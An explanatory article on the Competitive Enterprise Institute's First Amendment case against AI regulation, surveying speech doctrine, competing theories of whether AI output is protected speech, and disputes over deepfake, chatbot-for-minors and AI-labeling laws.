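# The Competitive Enterprise Institute's First Amendment arguments against AI regulation

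## What CEI is, and the free-speech law its case depends on

The Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI) is a libertarian policy group in Washington, D.C., that campaigns against government regulation in many industries, including artificial intelligence. Part of its case against AI rules rests on the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which bars government from abridging freedom of speech or of the press. The amendment binds Congress, federal agencies, states and cities, but not private companies, so a company may refuse to publish something that a government may not ban. CEI was making free-speech arguments long before AI became a political issue, and those arguments depend on tests that American courts have developed since the 1930s.

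### The organization and its people

Fred L. Smith Jr., a former policy analyst at the Environmental Protection Agency, founded CEI in 1984 and was its president until 2013, according to Ballotpedia's *Competitive Enterprise Institute*. CEI describes its aim in *Our Mission* as reforming "America's unaccountable regulatory state". It pursues this through studies, op-eds, comments to federal agencies, court briefs and meetings on Capitol Hill.

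Little is publicly known about CEI's funding. InfluenceWatch reports $7.1 million in contributions and grants for 2018. For 2024, Surf Wiki, which reproduces Wikipedia's article on CEI, lists revenue of $8.84 million and spending of $8.63 million. CEI is a 501(c)(3) nonprofit, and US tax law does not require such organizations to name their donors publicly. These totals therefore do not show how much of the money, if any, comes from companies that build AI.

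CEI's Center for Technology and Innovation covers AI, antitrust, telecommunications and online speech. CEI lists Jessica Melugin as the center's director, although its biography of her describes the job in the past tense. The biography lists a comment to the White House science office on AI regulation among her work. Clyde Wayne Crews, a fellow in regulatory studies, is CEI's other main commentator on AI. In May 2004, CEI announced that he was returning as vice president for policy. CEI has lately made its most detailed First Amendment arguments about broadcasting, where its main commentators are Brian Rankin, an adjunct fellow, and DJ Hatch, a telecommunications analyst.

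### A record on speech that predates AI

In March 2012 CEI filed a Supreme Court brief for Bulldog Investors, a hedge fund in a dispute with Massachusetts over what it could tell the public on its website. CEI also filed comments opposing the Obama administration Treasury Department's proposed new limits on election-related activity by nonprofit groups. It has opposed the Securities and Exchange Commission's practice of forbidding people who settle with the agency to deny its accusations. In 2024 the Supreme Court heard a case on whether Biden administration officials had unlawfully pressed social media companies to take down posts, a kind of informal pressure known as jawboning. Crews commented for CEI, which called the jawboning cases troubling.

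CEI has also had to defend its own speech. The climate scientist Michael Mann sued it for defamation in 2012. In 2016 the attorney general of the US Virgin Islands subpoenaed it about its work on climate change, and CEI formally objected.

CEI's fight with the Trump administration concerns the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses television and radio stations. Congress told the FCC to license in the "public interest" but did not define the phrase. In 2025, the FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, threatened ABC over remarks by the late-night host Jimmy Kimmel about the murder of the activist Charlie Kirk. Rankin then published a CEI study of the FCC's licensing powers. He warned that officials were using them against critical speech, according to CEI's *5 Legal Reforms To Consider as Government Officials Lean on Critics*.

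A companion article, CEI's *Public Interest Requires the FCC to Abolish the News Distortion Standard*, criticized the FCC's policy against deliberately slanting a factual report on a significant event. It cited a complaint that CBS had misleadingly edited an interview with Kamala Harris. FCC staff denied the complaint, but Carr reopened it for public comment while the agency was reviewing a merger involving CBS's owner, and the buyer made commitments about news coverage. CEI regards that as leverage over content.

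The dispute grew in 2026. In January the FCC warned that talk shows might not be exempt from the equal-opportunities rule, which requires a station that gives one candidate airtime to offer the same to rivals. According to TheWrap, the FCC then investigated ABC's *The View* for interviewing a Democratic Senate candidate. ABC and its Houston station, KTRK Television, petitioned for a ruling that the show is exempt as a genuine news interview program, and the FCC (2026) invited public comment. CEI filed a comment in the KTRK proceeding and signed a joint letter with other right-leaning groups. In the letter, quoted by TheWrap, the groups recalled pressure on speech from the left and added, "It was wrong then and it is wrong now." They predicted that a Democratic FCC would use the same powers against conservative radio.

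Meanwhile Carr had ordered eight ABC-owned stations to apply for license renewal years early. The FCC tied the order to an inquiry into diversity practices at Disney, ABC's parent company. ABC called it retaliation. In July the FCC said the reviews would also consider ABC's decision not to broadcast a Trump speech (U.S. Press Freedom Tracker, 2026). ABC sued in August. In CEI's *Disney sues FCC over alleged ‘retaliatory campaign’ against ABC*, Rankin said that broadcasters should make editorial decisions "regardless of whether an administration approves". Hatch was more guarded, saying the suit raised the question of how far the FCC's public-interest authority extends before it conflicts with the First Amendment.

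On November 25 a federal judge, Loren AliKhan, halted the early reviews, writing that "This is not a close case." The order is a preliminary injunction, which means that ABC will probably win but has not won yet. The judge found that ABC had so far met its burden of showing causation (Commander, 2026, *Judge blocks FCC review of ABC licenses as commissioner praises ruling*). She refused a wider order against informal threats because ABC had not specified the threats (Kunzelman and Bedayn, *Judge blocks FCC push for early license review for ABC*). The FCC says the ruling is wrong on the facts and the law.

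CEI can fairly claim to have made the argument against administrations of both parties. It is harder to know how much CEI would give up for the principle, because in nearly all of these disputes defending free speech also meant opposing regulation, which CEI would have done anyway.

### Is it speech, and does its content matter?

Suppose a baker hands out leaflets on the street. One side advertises her bread, and the other argues against a road the city wants to build. The city council could respond with several kinds of rules, and a court would treat them very differently.

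A court first asks whether the rule regulates speech at all. A council inspector checking a bakery's ovens raises no First Amendment issue, because baking is conduct. Leaflets, films, music and video games are speech, and some conduct that carries a message, such as burning a flag, also counts. The hard cases are laws that regulate conduct but also affect speech. For example, a law against racial discrimination in hiring will make an employer take down a "White Applicants Only" sign, and the Supreme Court has treated such a law as a regulation of hiring with an incidental effect on speech. This first question matters for AI because CEI's case depends on AI models or their outputs counting as speech or as tools for speech.

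Some speech gets little or no protection, including fraud, defamation, true threats and incitement to imminent lawless action. If the baker sells wheat bread as gluten-free, the city may punish her for the lie. These exceptions are old and narrow. In *United States v. Stevens* (2010), the Supreme Court rejected the argument that it could create another by weighing the value of a type of speech against its harm to society.

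If the leaflet is protected, the court looks at what triggers the rule. A ban on leaflets about the road is content-based, meaning it applies to speech because of its subject or message. A ban only on leaflets against the road is harder for the city to defend, because it restricts only one viewpoint. But a rule against stepping into traffic to hand out paper of any kind is content-neutral.

Courts can strike down a content-based rule even when the government had good intentions. In *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a sign code that set different limits for political signs, ideological signs and signs directing people to events such as church services, although the town had shown no evident hostility to anyone's message. The Court narrowed its approach somewhat in *City of Austin v. Reagan National Advertising* (2022), holding that a rule is not content-based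 merely because an official has to read a sign to apply it. Lawyers still disagree about which rules count as content-based.

### Compelled speech, *Zauderer* and *NIFLA*

Now suppose the council leaves the baker's words alone but orders her to add a sentence saying that the road will create jobs. This is compelled speech, a government requirement that someone say, print or attach a message. The Supreme Court ruled in 1943 that public schools could not make children salute the flag. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), it struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from candidates they had criticized, in part because the law intruded on editorial discretion, the protected choice of what to include in a publication. Courts usually treat an order to speak as content-based because adding a message changes what the speaker says. The Court also applied the principle to payments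 in *Janus v. AFSCME* (2018), a case in which CEI filed a brief, when it held that government employees need not pay fees to a union they have not joined.

Broadcasters have had less protection. Five years before *Tornillo*, the Court upheld the FCC's fairness doctrine in *Red Lion*. The doctrine required stations to present opposing views at their own expense, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Supreme Court Should Overturn the Fairness Doctrine* (2025). The Court reasoned that because frequencies are scarce, those who hold them owe the public something in return. Rankin wants the FCC to discard that idea. *Comments to FCC Regarding Statutory Equal Opportunities Requirements* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, goes further and argues that the scarcity cases are wrong and that the equal-opportunities rule is unconstitutional.

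There is a large exception for commercial disclosures. Philip Zauderer, an Ohio attorney, advertised that he would represent women injured by a contraceptive device and that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, but he did not mention that they might still owe court costs. Ohio disciplined him, and in *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985) the Supreme Court upheld the discipline for that omission. It reasoned that an advertiser has only a minimal interest in withholding "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about the terms of his services. The state may require such a disclosure if it is reasonably related to preventing deception and is not unjustified or unduly burdensome. The government usually wins under this lenient test. If the city makes the baker's advertisement state that her bread contains nuts, she will almost certainly have to comply.

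The scope of the test is less settled. In 2014, the federal appeals court in Washington held that the test also covers disclosures that serve purposes other than preventing deception, and upheld country-of-origin labels on meat. It is also unclear when a fact becomes controversial, since an accurate statement can still favor one side of a dispute.

The Supreme Court took up part of that problem in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018). A California law aimed at pregnancy centers that oppose abortion required licensed clinics to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion, with a telephone number. It required unlicensed centers to state, on site and in their advertisements, that they had no medical license. The Court found, by five votes to four, that both requirements probably violated the First Amendment.

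The licensed clinics' notice fell outside *Zauderer* because it described the state's services, not the clinics' own, and because abortion is a controversial topic. For the baker, the equivalent would be an order to advertise a city bakery's free bread. California could also have spread the information itself through a public campaign. The notice for unlicensed centers was closer to an ordinary factual disclosure, but the Court said it would fail even under *Zauderer* because California had shown only a hypothetical harm and the burden was heavy. A center with a two-word billboard might have to surround those words with a 29-word statement in as many as 13 languages.

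The *NIFLA* majority also declined to treat "professional speech" as a separate, less protected category. It said it was not questioning long-accepted health and safety warnings, or factual and uncontroversial disclosures about commercial products. Justice Breyer, in dissent, thought this reassurance would not hold and that the majority's reasoning put many ordinary disclosure laws at risk. Lawyers can still argue either reading, and a party challenging a label will cite *NIFLA* where the government cites *Zauderer*.

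### Permission in advance

The council might instead let the baker print whatever she likes, provided that an official approves the leaflet first. That is a prior restraint, a rule that requires official permission before speech can be published. Griffin, Georgia, had almost exactly this rule. A woman distributed religious pamphlets there without the city manager's written consent, and the Supreme Court struck the rule down in *Lovell v. City of Griffin* (1938). Courts presume that such rules are invalid. To punish speech after publication, the government must at least prove its case, but a permit system can stop speech through delay or refusal, and a cautious speaker may never apply.

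The presumption has limits. A city may require a parade permit for traffic and safety reasons if the official has clear standards to follow. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Court required a board that screened films in advance to decide quickly, go to court itself to stop a film, and bear the burden of proof there. The Court has allowed broadcast licensing because broadcast frequencies are scarce, but TechFreedom, a technology policy group that sided with ABC, says that making talk shows seek clearance as genuine news is "a system of prior restraint".

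### Which test applies, and who usually wins

If the council bans leaflets about the road, or orders the baker to praise it, the court will normally apply strict scrutiny. The city must then prove that the rule serves a compelling interest and that no less restrictive means would work. Governments rarely succeed, but Florida did in *Williams-Yulee v. Florida Bar* (2015), keeping its ban on judicial candidates personally asking for campaign money.

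Courts apply intermediate scrutiny to the rule about stepping into traffic. The rule must serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech, and it must not burden much more speech than necessary, though it need not be the mildest option. It must also leave the baker other good ways to reach people. Governments win some of these cases and lose others, but they do much better than under strict scrutiny. In 2014 the Supreme Court struck down Massachusetts's 35-foot buffer zone around abortion clinics because the state had not seriously tried narrower measures. In January 2025 the Court upheld the federal law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned in the United States. Limits on truthful advertising, such as a ban on printing the price of bread, face a similar intermediate test from *Central Hudson* (1980).

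Much depends on which test a court applies, so the two sides often fight hardest over that, and the court's choice is not always predictable. In 2004 the Supreme Court applied strict scrutiny to a federal law meant to keep online pornography from children, and left it blocked. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025) it applied intermediate scrutiny to a Texas law that makes pornographic websites check their visitors' ages, and upheld it 6–3. The majority reasoned that states may keep such material from minors and that the burden on adults was incidental.

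## How AI models and their outputs come to count as speech

CEI has said little about why a law on AI would regulate speech. It does not appear to have published anything that calls an AI model, or the text a model produces, speech or a tool for speech. Its October 2025 comment to the White House science office was an obvious place to make that argument. In the comment, CEI called federal preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, "likely the single best thing Congress could do" for AI, but it based that claim on Congress's power over interstate commerce and devoted most of its attention to antitrust (Competitive Enterprise Institute, 2025). In *Rules for Robots*, an earlier CEI report, James Broughel listed deepfakes and misinformation among the risks of AI and recommended judging proposed rules case by case.

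CEI has come closest on children's safety online. When the House passed the KIDS Act, Melugin responded for CEI that the act "harms access to protected speech". The act also sets safeguards for AI chatbots, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Chairman Guthrie Delivers Floor Remarks on the KIDS Act*, but CEI's summary of its objections mentions only age verification and product design.

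The phrase "access to protected speech" concerns readers and listeners. CEI also defends editorial discretion, both in Rankin's work on broadcasting and in a study by Melugin on whether the law should treat social media companies as common carriers, which, like railroads, must serve all comers. CEI therefore has the beginnings of two arguments about AI, one based on the public's right to receive information and one based on the developer's editorial choices. It has left two other arguments, based on computer code and the user's own expression, to other groups. Most of the work applying all four arguments to AI has also come from those groups.

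Suppose a state forbids AI companies to let their chatbots say that the governor broke a promise to cut taxes. Missouri's attorney general has already done something similar on a small scale, pressing AI companies over chatbots that did not rank Donald Trump first in a list of presidents. Genevieve Lakier, a First Amendment scholar quoted in Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump*, said the attorney general could not use the threat of a consumer protection case to change how the companies' products rank Trump. She assumed the state could not suppress the rankings directly. To establish that in court, someone has to show that the chatbot's answer involves a person's First Amendment rights.

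### Computer code

In the early 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program and wanted to publish it. The federal government classed encryption software as a munition and told him he needed an export license. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of the federal appeals court for the western states ruled for him, two to one. It reasoned that programmers use source code, the human-readable form of a program, to exchange ideas, much as mathematicians use equations, and that the license requirement was therefore a prior restraint.

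In these cases, the First Amendment right belongs to whoever writes or publishes the code. FIRE, a free-speech advocacy group, relies on them when it says that code's status as speech is long established. The Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024) argued to the Commerce Department that the First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict publication of open models, which anyone can download.

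*Bernstein* is a weak precedent. The appeals court withdrew the opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case, the government relaxed its export rules, and no binding ruling followed. The panel had also declined to decide whether all software is expressive. Daniel Lyons (2026), in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*, cites a stronger precedent, *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001). In that case, the federal appeals court in New York agreed that code is speech. But it upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did, not what it expressed.

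AI models fit these cases poorly. A language model's behavior depends mostly on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. No programmer writes them, and nobody can read them as a mathematician reads a proof. An article in Lawfare argues that language models are nonetheless "pure speech", because developers make them out of human expression in order to model it, but acknowledges that this is contestable. *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* (Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein, 2024), also in Lawfare, takes nearly the opposite view. It discusses a California bill to impose safety requirements on developers of the most advanced models, and argues that such limits on development generally raise no First Amendment issue.

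The argument that code is speech does little to help the company in the example of the voter and her chatbot, because the state has not stopped anyone from publishing a program or a set of weights. The company could object to having to alter its model to comply, but its main objection is about a sentence in the chatbot's output, which requires a different argument.

### The developer's choices

Florida and Texas passed laws limiting how large social media platforms could remove or demote posts. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not considered everything the laws covered. A majority also explained that a platform, like a newspaper editor, engages in its own expression when it selects, ranks and labels other people's posts. The Court offered this explanation to guide the lower courts, although the decision did not strictly require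 it.

Corbin Barthold's *AI + 1A* (TechFreedom, 2026) gives the fullest account of how *Moody* might apply to AI. An AI company chooses the text it trains a model on, uses further training to encourage some kinds of answers and discourage others, and adds guardrails against outputs such as instructions for building weapons. Barthold regards all of these as editorial choices. On this view, the First Amendment right belongs to the company and covers both these choices and the resulting outputs. Eugene Volokh, a First Amendment scholar, suggests more tentatively in the Hoover Institution's *AI And Free Speech* that a company that has trained its program to produce certain kinds of content may be expressing itself. The Cato Institute (2026) has made a similar argument against Colorado's law on AI and discrimination.

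As evidence, Barthold cites Google's image generator, which drew Black Nazis and Asian Vikings in early 2024. Many people accused Google of political bias, and the company changed the system. He infers that the public understood the pictures as opinions that Google controlled. The episode does show that Google had control, but a company can control a product without expressing views through it. Drivers who blame a carmaker for bad brakes don't suppose that the brakes express its views.

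Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined the majority in *Moody* but wrote separately about algorithms. If a platform's managers decide to remove posts that take a certain position, and build an algorithm to find them, the algorithm carries out a human choice. But if the managers leave a language model to determine which posts are hateful, Barrett asked, "has a human being with First Amendment rights made an inherently expressive choice"? She did not answer, and the majority did not address feeds that respond only to users' behavior. In Barthold's view, some judges have since treated the question as if she had answered it. He cites the chatbot case *Garcia* and two rulings from 2025, one from a federal appeals court and one from a North Carolina trial court.

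Barthold's main reply comes from *Hurley* (1995). The organizers of Boston's St. Patrick's Day parade had let almost anyone march but refused a gay group, and the Supreme Court held that Massachusetts could not make them include it. The organizers did not need a single clear message to have First Amendment rights. Barthold adds that they would have had the same rights if they had excluded nobody, so an AI company should not have to show that it chose each answer. He points out that Jackson Pollock did not know where every drop of paint would land. Barthold thinks it is enough that a human made a choice somewhere in the process and that the end product is expressive.

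That test may be too broad, since every machine involves some human choice. The parade comparison is also imperfect, because the organizers brought together people who had their own messages, while perhaps nobody had composed the chatbot's sentence about the governor before the chatbot produced it.

The company would have a good case if it had trained its chatbot to check politicians' promises against budgets and voting records, because the state would be overriding the company's judgment about how to discuss politics. Its case would be weaker if the answer emerged from the training data and nobody at the company had a view about the governor. If the company calls the chatbot's answers its own speech, it will also find it harder to disown an answer that falsely says the governor took a bribe.

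### The user's expression

FIRE prefers to describe AI as a medium or tool for expression. People hold the speech rights and exercise them through chatbots and image generators, as earlier generations did through the printing press and radio. Under this argument, the First Amendment protects what a person makes with the tool and, to some extent, the tool itself, because a state could silence pamphleteers by restricting their presses. The Supreme Court recognized that danger in 1983, when it struck down a special Minnesota tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used.

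The Columbia Journalism Review warns that if AI output is not speech, a reporter who drafts with a chatbot might be unable to resist a subpoena for an unpublished story or the prompts used to write it.

The argument is weaker when the person contributes less. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Of Slop and Swarms* describes a hypothetical man who tells an AI system to "take down all politicians who want to regulate AI" and leaves it to pick the targets, write the posts and choose where to publish them. A state then bans autonomous AI electioneering, and he sues. He has expressed a wish, but the thousands of posts are hard to call his speech when he never saw them. A similar question has come up for years in copyright law, which protects only works with a human author, and the article considers whether First Amendment law could borrow the same approach.

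If the voter were using the chatbot to write a letter to her newspaper about the governor's broken promise, the state's ban would plainly interfere with her own speech. But she only asked a question and read the reply. Asking for an answer does not make it her speech, so she needs to rely on her rights as a reader.

### The public's right to receive information

Barthold thinks this is the strongest argument, and for the voter it probably is. The right belongs to the reader and protects her access to outputs, whether or not the weights or the company's design choices count as speech.

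The most useful precedent is *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965). Under a federal law, the Post Office held back communist propaganda from abroad, including Corliss Lamont's copy of the *Peking Review*, unless the addressee returned a card asking for it. The Supreme Court struck down the requirement because it burdened Lamont's First Amendment rights, so it did not need to decide whether the magazine's publishers in China had such rights. Other cases upheld a householder's right to receive religious leaflets at the door and consumers' interest in learning the price of prescription drugs.

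Barthold cites *Smith v. California* (1959) against the possible objection that people have a right only to the information that remains after a state has regulated its source. In that case, Los Angeles had convicted a bookseller for stocking an obscene book without having to prove that he knew what was in it. The Court reasoned that booksellers facing such a rule would stock only books they had inspected, so the public would lose access to lawful books. An AI company threatened with punishment might likewise make its chatbot avoid whole subjects.

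In all of these cases, however, people had written the material. Barthold acknowledges that the Court has sometimes described the right to hear as completing someone else's right to speak. He answers that it has also treated hearing as valuable in itself, though he relies partly on a dissent and a plurality opinion. The right to receive information also needs some limit, because people can learn from almost anything. In *Zemel v. Rusk* (1965), a man who wanted to see conditions in Cuba for himself challenged the government's refusal to let him travel there. The Court rejected his First Amendment claim, noting that a ban on entering the White House without permission also limits what citizens can learn.

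Unlike the travel restriction, the ban on the chatbot's answer is meant solely to keep an opinion about the governor from the voter. Even a court that doubted whether anyone was speaking would have to explain why a state may choose which political claims she reads. She would have a harder time objecting to a rule that limited model development for reasons unrelated to ideas, such as a cap on electricity use.

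### *Garcia* and the missing speaker

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the company behind Character.AI, a service that lets users chat with invented characters. Her teenage son had killed himself after long exchanges with a chatbot modeled on a *Game of Thrones* character. The company asked the court to dismiss the case on First Amendment grounds, and in May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused. She accepted that the company could assert its users' right to receive speech. But she was "not prepared" to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was speech, because the company had not explained why words that a language model strings together should qualify. She drew on Barrett's question about human choice. She also let product liability claims proceed so far as they concerned the app's design and not the ideas its characters expressed.

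The judge put off deciding whether AI output is protected speech, and the parties settled before she returned to the question. Some accounts made the ruling sound more final than it was. The law firm Mintz (2025), for example, reported that she had ruled that AI output is not protected speech. A preliminary ruling by one trial judge does not bind other courts, and the settlement ended any chance that an appeals court would review this one.

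The legal scholar Peter Salib (2024) develops the theory that Conway's doubts suggest. He argues that an AI system's output is not its own protected speech, because the system has no constitutional rights. The output is not the company's speech either, because developers build these systems to produce almost any statement, including many that nobody at the company has thought of or would endorse. By the same reasoning, a child's remarks are not her parents' speech. Nor is the output the user's speech, because the user only asked for it. Salib concludes that if no one with First Amendment rights is communicating, there is no protected speech.

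Salib would give AI output some protection. He would treat it like listening or using a loudspeaker, activities that help people communicate and that governments may regulate under a less demanding test. He fears that full First Amendment protection would endanger safety rules, such as those to stop AI from helping someone make a biological weapon, because they have to restrict what a model can output.

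A related objection is that a language model arguably means nothing by the words it predicts, while the Supreme Court has asked in flag-burning cases whether the person meant to convey a message. Others begin from the purpose of the First Amendment. *The Declaration In the Age of General Purpose AI*, from Stanford Law School, argues that free speech belongs to natural persons because it is part of what makes their lives autonomous and meaningful.

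Lyons replies that courts have never required a human author. He points to *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), in which the Supreme Court gave video games full protection. But people write the dialogue in video games, so *Brown* shows that a new medium can qualify for protection but doesn't settle whether words composed by a machine do. Lyons claims only that many chatbot outputs are protected.

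Barthold would rather not look for intent at all. He cares about a text's effect on its reader, who can learn from writing of unknown origin. He also doubts that judges could measure human choice sensibly. A newspaper editor might run an article on a hunch, as a favor to a friend or on the toss of a coin, and nobody thinks the article's protection depends on how the editor chose it. His concern about the difficulty is fair, though copyright offices and courts already make similar judgments.

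Barthold answers the argument that chatbots are products by saying that books are products too, and that lawsuits like *Garcia* seek to hold a company liable for the message its chatbot conveyed. He acknowledges that some plaintiffs might still overcome a First Amendment defense by showing that a chatbot actively facilitated a suicide. He also accepts that states may regulate an AI company's data practices and cybersecurity.

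The ban on criticizing the governor would probably fail under either theory. Salib's milder test is for rules with some purpose other than suppressing ideas, and this ban has no other purpose. The choice between the theories would matter much more if a state prohibited chatbots from explaining how to culture a dangerous virus. A court following Barthold's reasoning would normally apply strict scrutiny to that rule because it singles out a subject, while a court following Salib's would apply a test that governments often pass.

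## The case against content bans, AI labels and required disclosures

AI laws rarely restrict speech as directly as a ban on criticizing the governor would. Legislators have restricted election deepfakes, tried to keep children away from some chatbots, proposed labels for AI-made media and ordered developers to publish information about their models. CEI has no known position on most of these measures. Its most relevant writing concerns online age checks and a $25 billion penalty against Meta, the owner of Facebook, for misleading the public.

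### Election deepfakes

In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes political parodies, posted a mock campaign advertisement that used an AI clone of Kamala Harris's voice to ridicule her candidacy. Elon Musk shared it on X. That September Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 2839, a California law against election deepfakes. According to Techdirt's *Court Quickly Rejects California’s Deepfake Law As Blatantly Unconstitutional*, Newsom said openly that he was trying to make X remove the video. Kohls sued, and in *Kohls v. Bonta* a federal judge blocked most of the law within weeks.

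AB 2839 covered altered audio and video that a reasonable viewer would take for an authentic recording. It applied to fakes of candidates, officials, voting machines or ballots that were "reasonably likely" to harm a candidate's chances or public confidence in the election. The law required a prominent disclaimer on satire and let anyone who received a forbidden video sue for damages.

Whether a machine can speak hardly matters here, because Kohls used AI to express his own view. A lie also doesn't automatically lose First Amendment protection. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court threw out the conviction of a man who had falsely claimed to hold the Medal of Honor. In *The Right to Lie with AI?*, Stewart and Littau (2026) count 20 states with laws against false photos, video or audio of candidates, and read *Alvarez* as strongly protecting false political speech. FIRE's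 *Wave of state-level AI bills raise First Amendment problems* points out that the Court has also never recognized a general exception for realistic images of another person.

In August 2025 the court struck down AB 2839, in a ruling that also covered a suit by the satirical website the Babylon Bee. *Babylon Bee 1, California 0* (Lyons 2025) explains that the law was content-based and so had to pass strict scrutiny. The judge agreed that honest elections are a compelling interest but found the law far too broad, because it required no actual harm and let people sue who had suffered none. He reasoned that California could have funded public education or answered fakes with its own speech. He also rejected the required disclaimer for satire, which he wrote would "kill the joke" and which could fill a phone's whole screen.

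The best argument for such laws is that a deepfake, unlike an ordinary lie, looks like direct evidence, a point Public Citizen, a consumer rights group, explains in its comment *FCC Proposal on AI-Generated Content in Political Advertisements*. A candidate falsely shown taking a bribe has to persuade voters not to believe what they saw, perhaps with only a day or two left before the election. The judge's preferred remedies, including the crowd-sourced fact checks on X, are weakest in that situation.

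That argument supports a much narrower law than California's. In 2018 the Supreme Court remarked that states may prohibit messages meant to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures. Courts would be more likely to uphold a law limited to fakes of that kind, which could cover robocalls like the one that imitated President Biden's voice to discourage New Hampshire Democrats from voting in their 2024 primary.

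A state can also ban the tool itself. Minnesota has banned "nudification" technology, which makes fake nude pictures of real people, and Musk's AI company, xAI, sued over the ban in July 2026. Masnick and Gellis, who write for the technology site Techdirt, are critical of both such apps and Musk, but the site's article on the suit calls the ban badly drafted and probably unconstitutional. The harm to victims is clear, and the dispute is about how much lawful image editing the ban also prohibits.

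### Chatbots and minors

The GUARD Act, a bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would keep anyone under 18 from using AI companions, which are chatbots designed to show empathy, ask personal questions and give emotional support, according to ITIF's *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids’ Best Interests on AI Companions* (2026). The bill would also require chatbots to disclose that they are not human, and it would create criminal penalties for companies that let minors use companions that solicit or produce sexual content. Rep. Valerie Foushee's office announced the House version in *Reps. Foushee, Moore Introduce Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Companion Chatbots* (2026). The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill in late April 2026, and at the end of June it was awaiting a full Senate vote.

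Supporters point to children who died by suicide after long involvement with chatbots. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation's *The GUARD Act Would Add Protections Desperately Needed for Children Using AI* names three, including the boy in the *Garcia* case, and argues that companies have not built proper safeguards. A supporter could add that the bill regulates a product's design, and that adults would keep access once they proved their age.

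John Coleman of FIRE criticizes the bill in RealClearWire's *Senate’s Rush To Regulate AI Chatbots Is Bad for Everybody* (2026). The bill would require every user to have an account and prove their age, and companies would have to freeze existing accounts until their owners complied. Coleman asks whether someone in an abusive relationship would still seek a chatbot's advice under these rules. He also objects to the bill's penalties for chatbots that "encourage" or "promote" certain material. Because developers cannot fully predict what a model will produce, he expects them to block far more than the law requires.

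How courts treat these objections will depend on how far *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* extends. The Texas law in that case applied to websites where more than one-third of the content was sexual material that the state considers harmful to minors (Calvert 2025, *Understanding Why the Supreme Court’s Ruling in Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*). FIRE reads the decision as covering only speech that a state may already keep from minors. On that reading, Congress could require age checks for sexually explicit chatbots but would need another justification for requiring them for a companion that consoles a lonely teenager or helps with homework. *Brown*, the video game case, is a further obstacle because the Court refused to let California ban the sale of violent games to children.

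Other courts have ruled more favorably for the states. In June 2026 the federal appeals court for Ohio and nearby states upheld Ohio's restrictions on minors' use of social media. Masnick and Gellis's site criticized the decision as resting on selected horror stories. The Supreme Court then let Texas enforce a law that requires app stores to block downloads by minors who lack parental consent, according to Law360's *Supreme Court Lets Texas Age Verification Law Stand*.

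In 2026 the Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI) marked the anniversary of the pornography ruling with a post subtitled "Age verification moves down the stack", meaning that age checks are moving from websites to the layers beneath them, such as app stores and operating systems. CEI has not applied this point to the GUARD Act, but it matters for AI. A teenager who wants a chatbot on her phone gets it from an app store, so a state can limit her access without passing a law about AI.

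An app-store law like Texas's leaves the decision to parents, but the GUARD Act would ban AI companions for minors even if their parents consented. ITIF objects that some children could benefit from companions that act as tutors, coaches or therapists. Overriding parents would hurt the bill under strict scrutiny, since the government would have to explain why parental consent was not enough. The ban on sexual companions for minors is much easier to defend than the ban on all companions.

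### Labels on AI-made media

In 2024 the FCC proposed requiring broadcasters and cable and satellite services to ask political advertisers whether their ads contained AI-generated content. If the ads did, the services would have had to disclose this on air and in the public files they keep on political advertising. The FCC did not adopt the proposal before the 2024 election, and adoption became unlikely when Brendan Carr, who had voted against it as a commissioner, became chairman in January 2025.

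It is unclear whether CEI commented on the proposal, but its work on broadcasting is relevant. The FCC relied partly on the public-interest power that Rankin wants to cut back. If he succeeded, a label rule for television would have to meet the same constitutional tests as one for newspapers or websites.

Brian Schatz introduced a broader bill, the AI Labeling Act, in the U.S. Senate on June 24, 2026, with Mark Warner and John Curtis as cosponsors. It would cover images, video and audio, according to Warner's office, which mentions scam calls in cloned voices and a fake photo of an explosion near the Pentagon that briefly moved the stock market in 2023 (*Warner, Schatz, Curtis Introduce Bipartisan Legislation To Provide More Transparency*, 2026). California has already passed a law requiring developers to attach disclosure data to generated media, and enforcement is due to begin in August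 2026 (Bloomberg Law, *AI Slop Drives States to Act as Federal Rules Lag*).

Suppose a woman uses a video generator to show the governor feeding the broken tax promise into a shredder. If the U.S. Senate's *AI Labeling Act of 2026* (2026) covered her video, the generator's maker would have to embed a clear notice that it was AI-generated. The company would also have to add machine-readable data giving the system, its version, and the date and time, but not the woman's identity. A platform showing the video would have to identify it as AI-generated and could not remove the data. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would enforce these duties and could make exceptions. The bill would also penalize people who knowingly falsify labels or sell tools for removing them.

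The notice is compelled speech. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that such requirements can face strict scrutiny, so the government would first try to show that the notice is commercial speech. It plausibly is commercial speech between the company and its customer, since it describes what the product made. But the woman isn't selling anything, and the notice would appear in her political satire. In *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), the Supreme Court held that commercial speech gets full protection when it is inextricably intertwined with fully protected speech. She could argue that this applies to her video.

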